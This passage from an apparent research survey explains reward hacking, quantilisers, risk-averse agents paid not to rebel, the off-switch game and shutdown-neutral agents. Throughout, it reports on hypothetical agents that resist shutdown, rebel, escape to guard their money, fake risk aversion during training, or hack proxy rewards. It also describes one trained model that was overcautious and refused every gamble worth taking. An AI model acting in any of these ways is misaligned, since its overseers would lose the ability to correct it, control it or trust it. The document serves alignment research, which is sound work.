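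The results are much better with light tails. If usefulness and the reward model's error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, the usefulness of the best policy grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then ask whether the problem is specific to KL divergence. They consider an agent that picks at random from all options scoring at least t, which is one way to build a satisficer. If the error is independent of usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail than usefulness, the average usefulness of the chosen option returns to the base policy's average as t rises. A satisficer with a very high threshold can therefore end up no better than an agent that picks at random with no threshold. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without limit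 as t rises. This matches the earlier results on simple selection.

#### Tests on open reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic base policy than Llama.

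Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. The highest-scoring sequences were only a few points above average and were extremely unlikely to come from Llama. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The same KL divergence would be enough to select the best of about 600,000 answers. The researchers therefore found no sign in these reward models of the heavy tails that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

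The evidence has several limits, most of which Kwa and colleagues discuss themselves:

- There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, so a better search might find much higher scores.
- Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.
- The favourable theorems require errors to be independent of usefulness, which is probably false in practice.
- The policies in the proof are only some of those that score highly, and training may not find them.

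Whether errors are independent of usefulness matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, usefulness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options whose usefulness is between −1 and 1, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of usefulness. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so selecting for higher scores never raises average usefulness much above 1.

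If reward models are light-tailed, dependence between their errors and true quality may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall during optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors may have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

Capping the reward prevents infinite scores, but it can create a new flaw in the objective. For example, profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prevent a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

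### Measuring the distance differently

A different measure of distance can stop rare answers from becoming so much more likely. The chi-squared divergence between a new policy P and a base policy Q is

χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

When an answer's probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.15 but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a related family, the Rényi divergences. It proves that limiting these divergences keeps the average score finite, and so prevents catastrophic Goodhart, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

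Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy.

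If gains are in units of the base policy's standard deviations, the guarantee is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r

To see why, split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part. A policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. The unrelated part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so it can account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy rises by 2. If χ² is 9, the unrelated part accounts for at most 1.31 of the rise. The remaining 0.69 or more comes from the true reward, which must therefore rise by at least 0.69 / 0.9, or about 0.77. If χ² is 25, the unrelated part could account for the whole rise, so the true reward is not guaranteed to increase.

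Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the two policies take in each state, but one unusual action can lead to a long series of states that the base policy never reaches. The researchers estimate the difference between the policies' frequencies with a neural network trained to tell their behaviour apart.

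In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and language-model training, penalties based on visited states led to higher true rewards than penalties based only on actions. In some settings, the researchers struggled to find an action penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking but weak enough to allow much improvement. Results also depended less on the penalty's strength with chi-squared than with KL. Kwa and colleagues note that basing the penalty on states instead of actions doesn't by itself solve the problem of heavy tails, because their theorem also applies to a KL penalty on states.

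The guarantee requires an estimate of r, so designers still need some reliable measurements of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adds robust optimisation to the same framework, which prepares an agent for the worst of the possibilities that designers consider.

### Stopping early

Developers can also limit optimisation by ending training before the true reward starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often such a fall occurs in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They used proxies that ranged from near copies of the true reward to very different ones, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes falls of any size,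 and the simulated worlds are much simpler than those of general-purpose agents.

The paper uses geometry to explain why training on a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along the face. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

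This suggests a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the proxy's direction is within 30° of the true reward's. As long as training moves within 60° of the proxy's direction, it is within 90° of the true reward's, so the true reward can't fall. The designer stops training as soon as it would turn more than 60° from the proxy's direction. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule always prevented a fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, because it often stopped training when continuing would have helped. The designer also has to know an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is difficult when nobody can write down the true reward.

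### Aiming at a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues want to avoid maximisation altogether. The agents in *Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* have a target for some quantity, and in the simplest version they try to make its expected value equal to the target. If one action produces an expected ten paperclips and another produces none, an agent with a target of nine takes the first with 90% probability and the second with 10%. Unlike a satisficer, it treats an expected total above the target as a failure too.

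This removes the incentive to produce as much as possible, but it doesn't exclude drastic actions. Suppose the agent could also take over a factory and produce a million paperclips. Taking over the factory with a probability of nine in a million, and otherwise doing nothing, also gives an expected total of nine. The agent needs some other reason to prefer the ordinary machine. Heitzig and colleagues propose giving it explicit safety criteria for choosing among the many ways of meeting its target. The agent's safety then depends heavily on those criteria, and an agent that maximised them could exploit their flaws.

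### What restraint costs

All the methods that keep an agent near a base policy depend on that policy's quality. *Embedded Agency* asks where designers would get a distribution they could trust, and how they would estimate its expected harm. Designers could use human behaviour, but people rarely demonstrate tasks that are beyond them. A language model trained on human writing covers more tasks, but it has also learned from descriptions of fraud and sabotage.

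Keeping an optimiser close to its base policy doesn't help if the proxy's worst errors are also close to that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small mathematical example with two proxies. The base policy has a true reward of 0.31. With the first proxy, an optimiser that can choose any distribution of outputs reaches a true reward of 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as optimisation pressure grows. A restricted optimiser, which can adjust only one parameter, finishes at 0.60. With the second proxy, the restricted optimiser has a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04. The base policy already produced the output that this proxy overrates, so the optimiser could exploit the error without moving far from the base policy.

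A power-seeking agent may likewise still seek power when it optimises less hard. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends Turner's analysis to other decision rules, including quantilisation. In the robot tree, a quantiliser whose base policy gives the four final states equal probability, and which picks from the best two, stays on three-quarters of the time on average, as a maximiser does. But the result depends on the base policy. If the base policy accepts shutdown 99% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 resists at most 10% of the time.

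The same bound also limits useful actions. If only one person in a trillion would think of a brilliant plan, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of choosing it, even if it knows the plan is brilliant. Finding such plans is one of the main reasons to build agents more capable than people.

Companies therefore have a reason to loosen the limit. With the normal scores in the earlier table, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average score by about half but makes the bound on harm 100 times as large. A company that keeps the extra profit and bears only part of the extra harm may find this worthwhile, and its competitors may follow. *Embedded Agency* warns that each reduction in q can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its limits in any agents it builds. If the base policy rarely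 builds maximisers, the bound makes the quantiliser unlikely to build one, but this protection weakens if building more capable software is part of the quantiliser's ordinary work.

Even a perfectly safe quantiliser wouldn't stop someone else from running a maximiser. Carey thinks quantilisation might suit tasks where an agent needs to do only somewhat better than a person, and where the instructions and demonstrations together cover everything important.

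## Making agents risk-averse about resources

Designers could let an agent maximise expected utility but change its utility function, instead of limiting how hard it optimises. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI agents so that money, computing time and other resources have steeply diminishing utility for them. Developers would still try to give the agents good goals. If an agent turned out to be misaligned, with goals its developers didn't intend, the developers could pay it to cooperate.

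Paying a risk-neutral agent not to rebel would cost too much. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. It thinks a rebellion has an even chance of winning it the whole universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth half the universe to the agent, so people would have to offer more than half. If the agent thought there was only a 51% chance that people would keep their promise, they would have to offer more than 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, of the universe.

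### The $394 offer

Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth, including the present value of its future income, and α determines how risk-averse it is. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and rises towards a ceiling of 1. With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $500 has a utility of 0.993, so any amount of wealth beyond $500 adds less than 0.01. This agent values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it would prefer a certain $40.

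For this agent, a rebellion with an even chance of success has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If people offer x dollars and the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

exp(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the agent discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has the same present value.

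More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the offer must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest offer, α = 0.01 | Smallest offer, risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | $11 | 10% of the universe |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | 99% |
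| 99% | 98% | no offer works | no offer works |

The risk-averse agent is still a maximiser, so it rebels whenever rebelling has even slightly higher expected utility than cooperating. It usually cooperates because it values a universe of resources hardly more than $500.

The same arithmetic applies to work that an agent would rather do badly. Suppose a piece of safety research would lower the agent's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral agent would want almost 2% of the universe in return for doing the research properly, while the risk-averse agent would want about $2.

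Developers could instead train agents to want points, which cost nothing, but an agent might learn to want points and still want paperclips without limit. Money helps with almost any goal, so Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training an agent to be cautious about money would also change how it values paperclips. An agent that valued paperclips linearly, and knew how many its money could buy, would have no reason to be cautious about money.

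### Why this utility function

Many concave utility functions would reduce the resources needed to get an agent to cooperate, but constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility also has an upper bound, so even unlimited resources from rebelling would have only limited value to the agent.

CARA agents also don't become bolder as they get richer. Adding an amount b to every possible result multiplies each exp(−αw) by the same factor, exp(−αb), so the agent ranks its options as before. This remains true if b is uncertain, as long as b is independent of the choice. An agent with utility x/(x + 50), which also has a ceiling, prefers the sure $40 to the coin toss when it has nothing but prefers the toss once it has $1,000. Only CARA and risk-neutral agents ignore background wealth and risk in this way. Ignoring them makes training easier, because developers can tell which gamble the agent should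 choose without knowing how much it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts money that goes to its other copies.

A CARA agent also stays cautious when bets are repeated. If it refuses a bet at one level of wealth, it refuses it at every level, so by Samuelson's proof it also refuses a long series of such bets. With some other kinds of risk aversion, an agent might accept the series, or many copies of the agent might all agree to gamble. Thornley and MacAskill therefore expect a CARA agent to keep its preferences when it reflects on them.

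A higher α isn't always safer. Suppose an agent can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the agent cooperates. With α = 0.1, stealing has 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the agent steals. A lower α makes cooperation more expensive, but it may still be affordable. With α = 0.000001, the smallest offer that secures cooperation rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a reasonable wage for a superintelligent worker. Developers therefore don't need to choose an exact value of α.

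### When payment isn't enough

No offer works if the agent thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. If it were certain of receiving $800, it would have a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. An extremely powerful agent might be that confident. Thornley and MacAskill hope that weaker agents will come first. These agents might suspect that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test, and people could pay them to help align their successors.

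A second problem is that the CARA function is bounded above but not below. This doesn't matter for money if an agent's wealth can't fall below zero. But training may also make the agent risk-averse about its final goal, and some outcomes are much worse than nothing. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − exp(−0.01n), where n is the number of happy lives minus the number of miserable ones. A 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 miserable lives lowers its expected utility by about 4.9, but no number of happy lives can add more than 1. This agent would refuse any instruction that carried such a risk, however much good it was likely to do. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an agent like this might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

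Payment helps if the agent can spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. Because of the exponential, an improvement of 394 units makes any large catastrophe about 51 times less bad by the agent's measure. The agent's decision therefore depends mainly on the risk of catastrophes in which it has no money to spend. Suppose an instruction multiplies the risk of catastrophe by k, and the agent expects to receive and spend its pay in a fraction m of catastrophes. Obeying multiplies the risk of an unmitigated catastrophe by k(1 − m), so the agent obeys if this is less than 1. With m = 50%, it tolerates up to a doubling of the risk, and with m = 90%, up to a tenfold increase. When the original risk is tiny, however, an ordinary instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would then obey only if m were above 99.9%.

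Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation. If an agent cares about welfare at all, rules, laws and human instructions should limit how it pursues welfare. They think risk aversion suits an agent that mainly wants to follow instructions better, because such an agent's idea of a catastrophe would be a flagrant act of disobedience.

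An agent this afraid of catastrophe can still prefer cooperating to rebelling, even when a successful rebellion would prevent a catastrophe. In their example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a successful rebellion. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success leaves a 10% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance, because the agent has a 51% chance of receiving money to mitigate it, so the agent cooperates. The argument depends on money being useful in a catastrophe. If only a takeover could help, the agent would have a strong reason to rebel.

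### Objections and replies

Developers who can make an agent risk-averse might also be able to give it good goals, and then they wouldn't need to pay it. But Thornley thinks risk aversion is easier to train. It works with almost any goal, and trainers can check with a short calculation whether an agent has chosen the right gamble, whereas it may be very hard for them to tell whether a million lines of code follow the user's instructions. A capable agent with ambitious goals could still pretend to be risk-averse during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope agents will learn risk aversion before they can deceive their trainers, but nobody can be sure of this yet.

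One critic suggested that people might benefit more from agents that take risks. A risk-neutral agent might rebel when it had little chance of success, and a failed rebellion would convince people of the danger much better than a confession would. A cautious agent might wait until it was sure to win, or avoid deals. Thornley replied that a risk-neutral agent would probably need more than a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a serious risk, and that people could pay agents for safety research as well as for evidence. The critic still thought risk-averse agents were probably preferable, but with much less confidence.

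Paying agents to confess could also encourage false confessions. To avoid this, Thornley would pay before any confession, for example by giving an agent $1,000 with few conditions and watching what it buys. An agent that spends the money on paperclips has revealed its goal. This works only if the agent believes the offer is real and doesn't expect the developers to punish it for its choice.

Alignment research raises a different difficulty, because people may not be able to recognise a good plan. If they pay for plans they like, the agent has a reason to flatter them. Thornley suggests a regular wage for following instructions, plus a bonus once people can judge the work properly. The agent then benefits if people survive and later approve of what it did, but it has to trust them to pay a bonus that may not come due for years.

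Outsiders could try to bribe or threaten the agent. Bribes are the smaller problem, since an agent with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the universe from someone else. On threats, Thornley argues that developers can watch the agent more closely than an enemy can, so the agent will find the developers' rewards and penalties more credible.

Another critic replied that the developers might take the agent's money by mistake, so the agent might prefer to escape and guard the money itself. Thornley answers that the agent cares mostly about its next $400, which a wage of $10 a day would provide within six weeks. This is convincing for an agent that spends its wages as it earns them. The critic's point is stronger for agents that save. An agent that has saved $10,000 would lose almost all its utility if it lost its savings, while another $400 would add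 practically nothing.

### Caution learned from small bets

Developers can let an agent gamble with small sums during training, but the resulting caution has to hold when the agent could gain vast resources. Some existing training may already help. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse.

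Thornley and MacAskill propose training agents on choices between real lotteries, and also paying them during ordinary reinforcement learning. The second method sets each payment so that every unit of reward adds the same amount of utility. For example, suppose a reward of 1 should add 0.1 units of utility. With α = 0.01 and no discounting, the first such reward comes with $10.54. Once the agent has $100, the same reward comes with $31.72, because each dollar now adds less utility. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore also the one a CARA agent would choose for the money. The method can teach caution only if more than two levels of pay are possible, since with two levels every agent tries to make the higher one more likely.

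The first experiments used simpler methods and hypothetical money. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question had a "Cooperate" option, which a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose, and a riskier option with a higher expected value.

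| Training | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions in which the best options tie | about 70% |
| Pairs of risk-averse and risk-neutral answers | 52% |
| No retraining, but an adjustment to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The researchers saw similar effects in four other models. They also trained a reward model that scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Caution can extend far beyond the stakes used in training, but Zhang and colleagues say it isn't consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. An agent that cooperated 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

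### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, tried describing the desired character instead of showing the model correct answers. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements about attitudes to risk and resources. One copy of a model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt. Another copy, the student, did not have it and answered 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. Training made the student's word choices more like the teacher's. None of the questions resembled the gambles in the test.

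This table shows how often each model chose the "Cooperate" option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The baselines are Zhang and colleagues' three retraining methods, which use questions in the same format as the test.

| Model | Untrained | Best student | Best baseline | That student's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 43% | 86% |
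| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 66% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 89% | 88% |

All four models could act cautiously when the constitution was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models learned to do so without it. These are the best results from twelve constitutions and three baselines, so a typical run would do worse. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than step-by-step procedures, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording. The Gemma models hardly changed during about the first two million tokens of training, then improved sharply.

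The results almost reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format. In four new tests, the models had to make the decision within a longer task, use a software tool, interpret probabilities given in words, or divide a budget. The Qwen students averaged 90% and 95%, while no baseline for those models exceeded 57%. On the Gemma models, the best baselines beat the students. One possible reason is that the original test required models not to explain their calculations, whereas the constitution required them to write the calculations out. In the budget test, the Qwen students typically wrote thousands of tokens before answering.

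The student based on Gemma-4-31B, which had the highest score on the original test, typically answered the budget questions in two tokens. It was too cautious every time and usually put nothing into the gamble. In a further test, it turned down all 64 gambles that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would accept, although the untrained model had accepted every one. Its constitution included the words "risk-averse, not timid". The student had learned to avoid gambles without learning which ones were worth taking, and the original test scores didn't show this.

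This student's caution about money extended to computing time but not to saving lives. The exception may be a good thing, given Thornley and MacAskill's warning about agents that are risk-averse about welfare. General knowledge scores barely changed in all four models, and the students' answers about seeking power changed only modestly.

The most consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate rewards over larger, later ones. Gemma-4-31B chose the immediate reward in 7% of questions before training and in 12% to 52% afterwards, depending on the constitution. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%. A control constitution about looking after a collection of minerals raised Qwen's rate to 53%, so some of its increase probably came from the training method and not from risk aversion. The control had no such effect on Gemma-4-31B.

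Impatience would make it more expensive to pay agents later for work that people can't yet judge. If an agent discounts future income at 10% a year, people would have to offer it about $633 in five years to match $394 today. At 50% a year, they would have to offer about $3,000.

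## Agents that are uncertain about the goal or leave options unranked

A risk-averse agent may accept a modest wage instead of rebelling, but it still has a fixed goal and ranks every option, so it will resist shutdown whenever resisting has higher expected utility. Two other designs each remove one of those features. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes agents that try to satisfy human preferences without being certain what those preferences are, and that learn about them from people's behaviour. Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference about how long they run.

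### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how an agent's uncertainty about its goal can give it a reason to accept shutdown. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is unknown. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0, and the robot maximises expected value to the human.

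If the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows the action's value allows it when it is worth +10 and vetoes it when it is worth −10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human knows something that it doesn't. It would have no such reason to leave alone a switch that went off at random.

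With a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is the smaller of these two quantities:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

The first is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm that a veto prevents. Both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. In this table, the action is still worth +10 or −10, and the last column is for a human who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

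| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

At 99% confidence, a perfect veto adds only 0.1 to the expected value, less than the human's mistakes take away, so the robot acts at once. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. Sometimes it's right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off.

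Their own model of human error makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human errs 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but only about once in 22,000 times when it is worth +50 or −50. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

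σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

π′ is the slope of π, so the first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

### A prior that leaves something out

The robot's uncertainty has to cover the mistake it is actually making. Suppose a robot manages a farm and considers many possible goals, all about crops and costs, and none about the river that its fertiliser will pollute. It thinks there is one chance in a million that the owner would be better off without its plan, and that the owner makes mistakes 1% of the time, so it has no reason to wait. If the owner reaches for the off switch anyway, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the plan is bad to only about 1 in 10,000, and the robot concludes that the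 owner has made a mistake. If that probability had started at zero, no protest could have raised it.

This objection is serious because designers want an off switch mainly for cases where they have made a mistake about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent overconfident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct", and they leave misspecified models to future work. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it could, and then decide for itself.

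In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's value more when it had more actions to choose from. Questions also take up people's time. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.5 in the example above, the robot should stop asking once it is more than 95% confident, even if the human never errs.

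### Fallible people and forced choices

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend the game to a robot that learns from examples of a person's choices. The robot uses these examples to estimate the person's utility function, then compares a new action with the status quo. It can take the action, do nothing or defer to the person.

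| | Robot certain of the utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | deferring is as good as the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | deferring is never optimal | depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

A robot that is certain of its utility estimates expects a fallible person to pick the worse option some of the time, so it sees only a downside in deferring, even if its estimates are wrong. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. Robots that used only the best-fitting utility function never deferred, while robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did.

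They conclude that deference to fallible people requires an explicit model of uncertainty, and that designers shouldn't rely on neural networks that give only a single prediction. The proof applies to robots that decide whether to defer by comparing expected payoffs. A language model that has learned to stop when asked may do so without making this comparison.

Benavoli and colleagues also criticise how companies collect human preferences. Annotators usually have to say which of two answers is better, even if they can't rank them. Suppose a shop manager has to choose between two replies to a customer who wants a refund:

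| Reply | Customer goodwill | Saving money |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 8 | 2 |
| Ask for the product back first | 4 | 7 |

If the manager gives both goals equal weight, asking for the product back wins by 5.5 to 5. If goodwill gets 60% of the weight, an immediate refund wins by 5.6 to 5.2. Small day-to-day changes in the weights will reverse the choice. A robot that assumes the manager has one fixed utility function will see these reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to the manager.

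The remedy is to let people say that they can't rank two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. The robot treats one option as better than another only if none of these functions ranks it lower. Then deferring to a person who makes no other mistakes is never worse than the alternatives. Forcing people to choose does the most damage when the robot is already too certain, because a robot that models its uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems inconsistent.

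### Ranking only lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to leave some options unranked. These agents would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would prefer making five in an hour to making four in an hour, but would have no preference between making four in an hour and making a thousand in a day. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it and has no preference if it chooses at random.

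Indifference between long and short lives wouldn't be enough, because one more paperclip in the long life could lead the agent to resist shutdown, and one more in the short life could lead it to seek shutdown. POST instead requires preferential gaps, like the one between the egg and the wedding album, that remain however much either option is improved. An agent with such gaps can still avoid exploitation by sticking to its plans.

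Thornley illustrates the effect with an agent that wants paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it.

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of running for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown here. A POST agent (one with preferences only between same-length trajectories) compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley calls this neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to make a longer or shorter life more likely.

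The argument from POST to neutrality has two main steps. First, Thornley points out that a competent agent is never completely certain how long it will run, so both choices leave every length possible, as they do in the table. The agent is therefore not choosing at random between definite lengths, which might lead it to resist shutdown half the time. Second, he assumes that an agent won't give up anything to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. Similarly, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream they get from a prize wheel won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

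*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger condition that also covers choices in which one option is better for some lengths and worse for others. The agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length without weighting it by that length's probability. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves roughly like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

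A neutral agent doesn't need good goals, which is a major advantage over Russell's design. Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard for when developers have failed to give an agent the right goals. But neutrality prevents resistance only if the agent would have to give something up to resist. It wouldn't stop an agent from delaying shutdown if the delay required no sacrifice, or if the same action also produced more paperclips at every trajectory length. According to a discussion of the proposal, a POST agent might also build other agents if this helped at every length. Exact copies would also be neutral, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, but neither point guarantees that people would notice in time.

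### Training agents to be neutral

The training method places an agent in the same situation many times and reduces its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random. The reward in round i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant below 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The agent's score is c, and m is the best possible score for that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in all of the first three rounds. In the fourth round, the best short life earns 0.9^1.5 = 0.85 and the best long life earns 0.9^(−1.5) = 1.17.

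Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested this method on simple agents that collected coins in a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks in grids they hadn't seen during training, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. In an updated version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, agents trained this way with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. A score of 0 means always choosing the same run length, and 1 means choosing between two lengths with equal probability. The neutral agents also collected more of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents.

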